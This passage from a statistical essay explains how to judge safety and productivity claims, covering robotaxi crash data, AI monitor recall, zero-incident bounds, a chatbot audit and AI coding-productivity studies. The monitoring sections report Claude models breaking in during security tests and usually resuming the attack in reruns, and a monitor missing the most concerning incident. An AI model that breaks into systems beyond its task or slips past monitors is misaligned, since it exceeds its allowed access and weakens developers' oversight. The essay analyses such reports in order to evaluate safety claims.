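The favourable results have the same limit. Shares of crashes add up to 100%, so if automated cars have a smaller share in some situations, they must have a larger share in others, however safe they are. Abdel-Aty and Ding's analysis is more complex because it uses matching, but matching can't make up for the missing mileage data. Their supplement treats accidents per distance travelled as a separate question. The crashes of automated and human-driven cars also come from records with different reporting thresholds, which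 biases the odds ratio if the extra minor contacts recorded for automated cars are more common in turns or at dusk.

Jang also compared only crashes, but limited the automated vehicles to driverless cars and used several definitions of a police-reportable crash. The share of driverless cars' crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers. The two studies include different vehicles and define turning differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the other study's figure of 1.98 for turning.

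Data on crashes alone can support a claim about risk when one party to the crash serves as the comparison for the other, as in the matched pairs of car occupants. For rear-end crashes, Jang compared how often automated cars hit another vehicle with how often another vehicle hit them. The ratio was 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers. If automated cars braked abruptly and so got hit more often, the ratio would exaggerate their advantage. Teoh and colleagues had Waymo's mileage, and found that its cars hit others from behind 91% less often and got hit 40% less often. Those results give a ratio of 0.15 (0.09/0.60), close to Jang's, and for Waymo's cars, at least, the low ratio wasn't due to getting hit more often.

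### Why severe crashes are safer to compare, and what they cost

An airbag deployment is hard to overlook and usually leads to a police report, so the chance that a crash is recorded should differ less between Waymo and human drivers than it does for scratches. Waymo's airbag result therefore does not depend on a disputed underreporting percentage, and any unreported human airbag crashes would make the true reduction larger than 82%.

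Even an outcome that sounds severe, such as a tow, can mean different things for automated and human-driven cars. Federal reports record 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, but 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Jang attributes the gap to fleet policy, because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When any tow counted as severe, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

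Rare outcomes also take many more miles to measure. This table gives estimates, based on Waymo's March benchmarks, of how far a fleet with exactly half the human risk would have to drive before a 95% confidence interval excludes equal risk.

| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | About 4 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.68 | About 10 million |
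| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | About 70 million |

A larger difference in crash rates takes fewer miles to detect. Waymo's 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 50. Even after allowing for chance, the reduction would still be at least 82%. But such a small count is sensitive to missing information. Waymo takes severity from police reports and records it as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two of those unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

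The results for single cities are weaker still. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Austin, where it had driven 15.8 million miles by March. Human drivers would have had about 2.7 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none about 7% of the time. Waymo publishes no comparison for fatal crashes alone because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference.

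## Judging safety claims from AI developers' monitoring records

A harmful session with an AI system may leave no obvious sign, so developers run monitors, which are programs (often language models themselves) that scan sessions and flag suspicious ones for review. Developers then publish the number of flags or banned accounts, or a statement that they found nothing serious. To interpret these reports, readers need to know how much the monitor missed, which nobody can learn from the flagged sessions alone.

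### The verification problem

Suppose a monitor scans a million sessions and flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm a serious failure in 500 of those. The developer knows that 5% of the flags are correct (the monitor's precision), but not what share of all failures the monitor flagged (its recall, called sensitivity in medicine). Recall is 100% if the million sessions contained 500 failures and 10% if they contained 5,000, and the flagged sessions would look the same in both cases.

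Medical researchers have the same problem when mainly people with an abnormal screening test have a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. That figure is too high because patients with a normal scan were much less likely to have a biopsy. Applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives about 67 cancers with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, so the scan actually detected 57%.

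Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. To apply it to the monitor, reviewers need to check some unflagged sessions. Suppose they pick 5,000 of the 990,000 at random and find 2 failures. Then

estimated missed failures = 2 / 5,000 × 990,000 = 396

estimated recall = 500 / (500 + 396) = 56%.

This estimate also uses weighting, with each of the two failures counting as 198. It works only if a session's chance of review depends on nothing but the monitor's result. If reviewers had picked the 5,000 sessions because customers complained about them, the estimate of 396 would probably be too high. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that precision also becomes unreliable when other information influences who gets checked, as it would if staff reviewed only the most alarming flags.

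Precision is the easier figure to obtain, and according to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), it is what people usually report when they validate AI-produced labels. That paper examined a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Removing the advertisements wrongly labelled remote barely changed a pay comparison, but the remote advertisements the model missed distorted it. The model caught short advertisements that announced remote work at the top but missed long ones that mentioned it once, which tended to be for better-paid jobs. A monitor with the same weakness would miss more failures in long agent sessions, which would bias comparisons between products whose sessions differ in length.

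Precision also depends on how common failures are. The monitor in the example wrongly flags about 1% of harmless sessions. Its precision would be 98% on a test set in which half of the sessions were failures, compared with 5% in real use. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for settings where 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful.

### How much two findings can settle

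Two failures in 5,000 sessions is such a small count that each additional finding would change the recall estimate a great deal. The count's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which means the monitor missed somewhere between 48 and 1,430 failures, and its recall could be anywhere from 26% to 91%.

| Failures found in 5,000 unflagged sessions | Estimated missed failures | Estimated recall |
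|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 198 | 72% |
| 2 | 396 | 56% |
| 3 | 594 | 46% |
| 5 | 990 | 34% |

Cronin and Vickers found a real example of this in a study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer. The study had 435 participants and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because no one with a negative swab turned out to have the disease. If one person had, the figure would have fallen to 70%.

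If reviewers wrongly see a failure in one of the 5,000 sessions, the estimated total rises by 198 failures that never happened, so it is worth having a second person check each failure they find. Checking 50,000 sessions and finding 20 failures would give the same estimate of 56% but narrow the interval to between 45% and 67%. Developers can save some of that work by sampling more heavily where they expect misses, as long as they weight the results accordingly and still sample from all the other sessions.

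### Claims that nothing happened

A developer may report that it ran 10,000 sessions without a serious incident. If each session has probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 sessions, the limit is 0.03%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%, which is not very reassuring for a routine procedure.

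The rule assumes that the developer would have detected every incident. If it would detect only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). For 10,000 sessions and a d of 20%, the limit is 0.15%, five times the usual figure. If d is unknown, the developer can't put a limit on the rate, however many sessions it ran. The sessions must also resemble those the claim covers, because 10,000 sessions from one customer may all avoid a problem that occurs in other customers' sessions.

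*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions against using these limits to compare options. If a new agent has had no incidents in 1,000 sessions and an old one has had none in 10,000, their limits are 0.3% and 0.03%. The limits differ only because the old agent has been used in more sessions, so they don't show that the new agent is ten times as dangerous.

Sometimes d is zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, used Claude without its bioweapon filters. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so the absence of reports about those 133 million exchanges gave no evidence about whether they were safe. Anthropic still had the transcripts to review, which is a good reason for developers to keep more than their monitors'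 output.

### An audit of a mental health chatbot

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, audited the company's mental health chatbot, Ash. As part of the audit, they drew 20,000 sessions at random from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model read each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80. In 3 of the 80, all involving self-harm, Ash had not provided crisis resources.

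Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 3/800, or 0.38%. The 800 is a poor denominator because it includes 264 sessions that clinicians found to be false alarms. A judge with twice as many false alarms would have made the chatbot look safer. Dividing by the 80 confirmed sessions gives 3.8%, but leaves out the genuine cases the classifier had caught.

The random check gives a better estimate of the failure rate. Clinicians who hadn't seen the flags read 600 of the 20,000 sessions and found 6 that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That 1% rate suggests about 200 such sessions in the full sample, so the three known failures would be about 1.5% of them. Because six is a small count, a failure rate anywhere from 0.7% to 3.8% is plausible, and any failures the judge missed would raise it.

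Ash had provided crisis resources in all six sessions. The researchers apply the 3/n rule to the 600 and conclude that at most 0.5% of sessions end in a failure. This is correct, but a chatbot that never provided crisis resources would fail in only about 1% of sessions, because the other 99% don't involve self-harm. For users at risk, the relevant count is no failures in six sessions, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 46%. (The 3/n rule needs more than about 30 cases, so this comes from an exact calculation.)

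The judge had flagged all six sessions as well, so Stamatis and colleagues give its recall as 100%, with an interval from 54% to 100%. Dividing the three failures by 54%, they estimate at most about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 sessions. But they treat the count of three as exact, and allowing for chance in it would raise the limit to about 16. They also assume that the judge detects failures as reliably as other sessions about self-harm, which is doubtful because indirect wording that makes the chatbot fail may also make the judge miss the failure.

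The audit is still much more informative than a count of flags would be. Given its results, Ash is fairly unlikely to have often ignored users who talked about suicide, at least among people willing to share their data. But the audit doesn't show that 99.6% of users at risk received help.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic described a much larger search in its September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins during security tests. The company had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts,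 and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Most of the 481 million transcripts probably had no internet access, so they couldn't have contained a break-in and shouldn't count towards n in the 3/n rule. Counting all of them gives a limit of six incidents per billion transcripts, which is probably too low. The search found all four known incidents, but that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 40%. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unknown ones. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the monitor missed the one that most concerned the company.

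A random check of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much with incidents this rare. If the search had missed ten incidents among the remaining 472 million transcripts, reviewers who read 5,000 of them would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any. A developer could instead mix in test transcripts that contain known incidents and count how many the search finds. With 100 varied test cases, it could estimate recall to within about ten percentage points, though only for incidents that resemble the test cases.

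Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts beyond the period of the incidents. An outside search that uses different methods is more convincing than a second search by the same company. Until METR reports, the four incidents are best treated as a minimum, though Anthropic's own search makes it unlikely that there were dozens of similar break-ins with obvious signs of internet access.

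### Why flags and bans rise

Suppose the developer in the first example improves its monitor. The next million sessions produce 20,000 flags and 700 confirmed failures, and a random check of 5,000 unflagged sessions finds 1 more. That suggests the monitor missed about 196 failures (1 / 5,000 × 980,000), for an estimated total of 896. Flags have doubled and confirmed failures have risen by 40%, but the estimated total is the same as before.

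The number of flags can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. The judge in the Ash audit flagged 576 of 10,000 sessions in September 2025 and 224 of 10,000 in December, a drop of 61%. Between those months, Slingshot had raised the threshold for a flag from one positive reading out of four to three, because clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms. With the December threshold, September would have had 258 flags, and the drop would have been 13%. Developers can usually correct for such changes by running the same monitor, old or new, on sessions from both periods.

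A monitor may also start to cover more activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. Flags from that autumn will therefore be drawn from more sessions than flags from the spring.

Bans are harder to interpret because they depend on both what a developer detects and what it decides to punish. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports nearly eight times as many, 11.4 million, for the first half of 2026.

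The page for 2026 doesn't give a reason for the jump or the total number of accounts. Claude may have gained many users, Anthropic may have become better at detecting violations, or more people may have tried to misuse Claude. A ban also doesn't always mean harmful use, since Anthropic may ban people for opening an account from an unsupported location, according to its help page. Between the August 2025 and January 2026 editions, the stated grounds for bans widened from the usage policy alone to include the terms of service and regional rules. This might help explain why bans doubled in late 2025, but the wording was the same before and after the eightfold rise.

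Appeals give some information about wrongful bans, but they have another verification problem because appealed bans may not be typical of all bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed, compared with 4% in late 2024. About 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes if appealed bans were typical, but only about 42,000 if everyone wrongly banned appealed. The true number is probably between these, and a second review of randomly chosen bans would narrow the range.

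Anthropic's child safety figures are easier to use because they separate detection methods. Of its 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. If improving the classifier later raises the total, readers can see whether reports from file matching also rose.

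### Failures that a monitor prevented

Some monitors block an action before it takes effect, and a developer may count each block as an incident prevented. But nobody saw what the action would have done. It might have been harmless, it might have failed on its own, or the user might have stopped it. If a monitor blocks 300 actions and one in ten would have caused damage, it prevented 30 incidents. Even if reviewers agree that all 300 looked dangerous, that doesn't show the monitor prevented more than 30.

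A record of prevented failures can also make the safer system look worse. Srivastava and Sah give an invented example of a lender whose AI makes 1,000 credit decisions a month, 30 of them faulty. The table compares two ways of running the AI.

| | Faulty decisions | Stopped in time | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little human oversight | 30 | 4.5 | 25.5 |
| People review larger loans | 30 | 25.5 | 4.5 |

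Human review prevents 82% of the harm, but it also produces nearly six times as many near-misses. A regulator who saw only the near-miss log would wrongly conclude that review makes the system less safe. It would also be a mistake to fault the monitor for catching none of the harm that occurred, because any monitor that blocks everything it recognises will have caught none of that harm, however good it is.

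Developers can estimate what a blocked action would have done by letting the agent continue in an isolated copy of the system. Anthropic did something similar with one of the break-ins, in which the model had stopped its attack by itself. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky. But Anthropic acknowledges that simulations can differ from real use. Where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, a developer could randomly assign sessions to a monitor that blocks actions or one that only logs them, then look for damage equally carefully in both groups.

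These checks require records of ordinary sessions as well as flagged ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers retain agents' activity logs and give them to incident investigators on request. If a developer deletes unflagged sessions after a week, no one can later find out how many failures its monitor missed.

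## Judging effectiveness claims from people who chose to use AI

Claims that AI makes people more productive usually rest on how long tasks took with and without it, and users' own choices filter which tasks are measured. Usage logs include only tasks that someone thought worth giving to an AI, while experiments leave out tasks that nobody was willing to do without one.

### The same 100 tasks in an experiment and in a log

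Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would cut the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40.

| | Tasks on which AI saves 10% | Tasks on which AI saves 50% | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60 | 40 | 26% |
| Experiment | 60 | 20 | 20% |
| Usage log | 10 | 40 | 42% |

A coin toss decides whether she may use AI on each task she submits to the experiment. Before the toss, she withholds half of her tasks of the second kind because she would hate to do them by hand, so randomisation can't correct for this. In her ordinary work she uses AI for all 40 tasks of the second kind and only 10 of the first, so the log is biased in the other direction.

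The direction of both errors depends on whether she guesses correctly where AI helps. If she wrongly thought it helped most with the first kind and withheld 20 of those instead, the experiment would give 30%, which is too high.

The right figure also depends on the claim. AI saves 42% of her time on the tasks she chooses to give it, and it would save 26% if she used it for everything. An employer deciding whether to pay for the tool may instead care about what she saves with her actual habits, which is 21 hours out of 100, or 21%.

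### Why METR changed its experiment

In the first half of 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a larger experiment in August with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took, producing data on more than 800 tasks.

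METR (2026) explained in February that this design no longer gave a reliable answer. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

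| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the new figures probably understate how much AI helps, because the data leave out the developers who expect the most from AI and the tasks on which developers expect it to help most. It also thinks developers probably gain more from AI now than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, not tasks. METR believes only a minority of tasks are missing, which limits the error.

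METR's inference about the direction depends on developers' expectations being roughly right, and its first experiment had shown that developers could badly misjudge their own speed-up. The blogger TFD checked this with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). AI cut completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This supports METR's inference only weakly, because TFD gives no uncertainty intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly for the larger gap it produced.

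TFD also includes a rough guess that a complete set of tasks and developers would show a saving of 20%, rather than the 6% in the data. Most of the increase comes from assuming that half of the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the developer with the highest estimated saving. Adding only the missing tasks would raise the figure to about 9.5%. TFD deliberately favours high values and doesn't offer 20% as a best estimate.

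Tasks were also filtered after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose AI cuts the time for every task by a quarter. By hand, half of the tasks take 4 hours and half take 12, so the averages are 8 hours without AI and 6 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks they have to do by hand, the average without AI falls to 6.7 hours, and AI seems to save only 10%. According to TFD, METR's analysis adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take by hand. This adjustment would help with tasks they expected to be long, but not with those that turned out longer than expected.

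Some of the recorded times were also doubtful, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how much time they had spent on the first task.

### Time savings estimated from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is based on 100,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the time saving was about 80%.

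Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see work done after the conversation, and that people probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at. The unseen work alone could make a large difference to the time saved. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, the saving is 80%, but it drops to 47% if the user then spends half an hour checking and fixing the result.

To check Claude's judgement, Anthropic gave it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the real times was 0.44, not much worse than the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But this tests only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI, and the estimated time saving also depends on its estimates of how long people spent with AI.

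Anthropic then calculated that current AI models could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year over a decade. It sensibly assumed no saving for types of task that didn't appear in the sample. But it applied the observed saving to every instance of the types that did appear. If the programmer's 100 tasks were all of one type, this method would count a 42% saving on all of them.

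A week before explaining the problems with its experiment, METR (2026) published a similar analysis of its own staff. It covered 5,305 transcripts from seven people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken by hand, and the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent, depending on the person. METR's researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became.

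People give agents work they would otherwise have skipped, so counting all of it as time saved can overstate the benefit. In a small check on one person's tasks, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. Suppose somebody spends 2 hours with an agent on work that would have taken 10 hours by hand, a speedup factor of 5. If 4.7 of those 10 hours were for work that would otherwise have been skipped, the agent replaced only 5.3 hours of work, and the factor is 2.65. The extra work may still have had some value, so the fairest figure is probably between 2.65 and 5.

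The experiment's lower bound and the transcripts' upper bound can't be combined into a range for a single true value, because the experiment covers open-source developers and the transcripts cover seven METR employees. Unlike the worst-case bounds discussed earlier, both also depend on assumptions about how people choose their tasks.

### Counting the attempts that failed

Estimates from a usage log can also exaggerate savings if they count failed attempts as finished work. Suppose someone gives an AI ten tasks that each take 60 minutes by hand, and spends 12 minutes on each with the AI. The saving appears to be 80%. If three attempts fail and the person has to do those tasks by hand, the total is 300 minutes, compared with 600 without the AI, so the saving is 50%.

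METR's researcher tried to account for failures by keeping the time people spent on failed or abandoned work in the total, while the language model was supposed to give that work no credit. The model still tended to count a session as successful when the user closed it without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a new session was a second attempt at an old task.

The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast after studying how often Claude succeeds. Complex tasks offered larger savings, but Claude also failed at them more often, so ignoring failures overstates the savings most for those tasks.

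Counting abandoned attempts makes a log more accurate about the tasks people tried with an AI, but it doesn't add the tasks they never gave to one, such as the 50 missing from the programmer's log.

### More code, but not many more releases

A finished task may still be far from something a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used them. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, a pull request asks colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a version packaged for users. The table shows the increase in each, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

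| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents a developer supervises | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported | 30% |

An advertisement could truthfully cite almost any row. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release what the AI writes. Outside GitHub, too, they found that more output didn't bring more use. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

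The 180% figure for commits adds an effect measured on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to effects measured on people who adopted agents in 2025, so no group of developers showed that increase. It also averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit to two raises the average more than someone who goes from 100 to 110. For the most active quarter of developers, the same three effects add up to about 90%.

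The last row also describes different people. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage increase in releases only for developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users. A developer whose first release was possible only because of AI couldn't count toward the 30%. The sum for releases also leaves out agents working alone, because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits would still have risen by 145%.

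People may also adopt a new tool just as they are about to get busy. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI as negative controls. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. For GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, the estimate was 14%, which the researchers interpret as no lasting effect. A bias of this size is too small to explain a 109% rise in commits. It could explain much of a 20% rise in releases, although they report that the products without AI had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every stage.

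The choice of tool also filters who is being compared. Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code and by 43% among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent. Claude Code runs mainly from a text command line, which may attract more skilled programmers, so the gap doesn't show that Claude Code is the better product.

### When a company tells everyone to use AI

A firm-wide mandate might seem to remove developers' choice about using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company's records include pull requests written with and without AI, so its developers couldn't withhold tasks from the study the way developers did with METR.

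Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and got a main estimate of 1.46 times.

The increase was only 12% when people started using AI. The rest of the 1.46 grew with the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated, and some of that may be reverse causation, since people who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other methods range from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

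Developers still had a choice under the mandate. Of the 564 in the analysis, 113 never used the AI tools, and the others decided when to start and how heavily to use them. Early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues even before adopting the tools. Comparing developers with their own past removes that confounding, but not the error from someone starting to use AI in the same month as a busy project.

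A target can also change what people count. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers probably weren't splitting requests in half to double their count. Some of the time they saved may have become work for others. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company also didn't limit AI spending and had a lot of new code, where AI helped most, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

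### Giving access by lottery

A company could instead decide by lottery which developers get an AI tool, let them use it as they like, and count all of their work. In the invented example, this would give the 21% figure the employer wanted. Developers wouldn't have to submit tasks in advance, so they couldn't withhold any. If the company counted releases and reviewers' time as well as code, it would also see whether the gains reached customers or created extra work for colleagues.

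METR has considered randomising by developer but points out that this makes the other selection problem worse. Someone who dislikes doing half their tasks without AI will dislike doing all of them that way even more, and may refuse to join. The results would also be less precise, because the comparison would be between 57 people instead of 800 tasks.

People who lose the lottery may still use AI on a private account. If they used it on half as many tasks of each kind as the winners, they would finish the 100 tasks in 89.5 hours, compared with 79 for the winners. The tool would then appear to cut working time by 12% instead of 21%.

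An employer can reduce refusals by using the lottery to decide only when each team gets a new tool, since every team eventually gets it. But most developers already use some AI, so this would measure what the new tool adds to their existing AI tools, not how AI compares with working without it.
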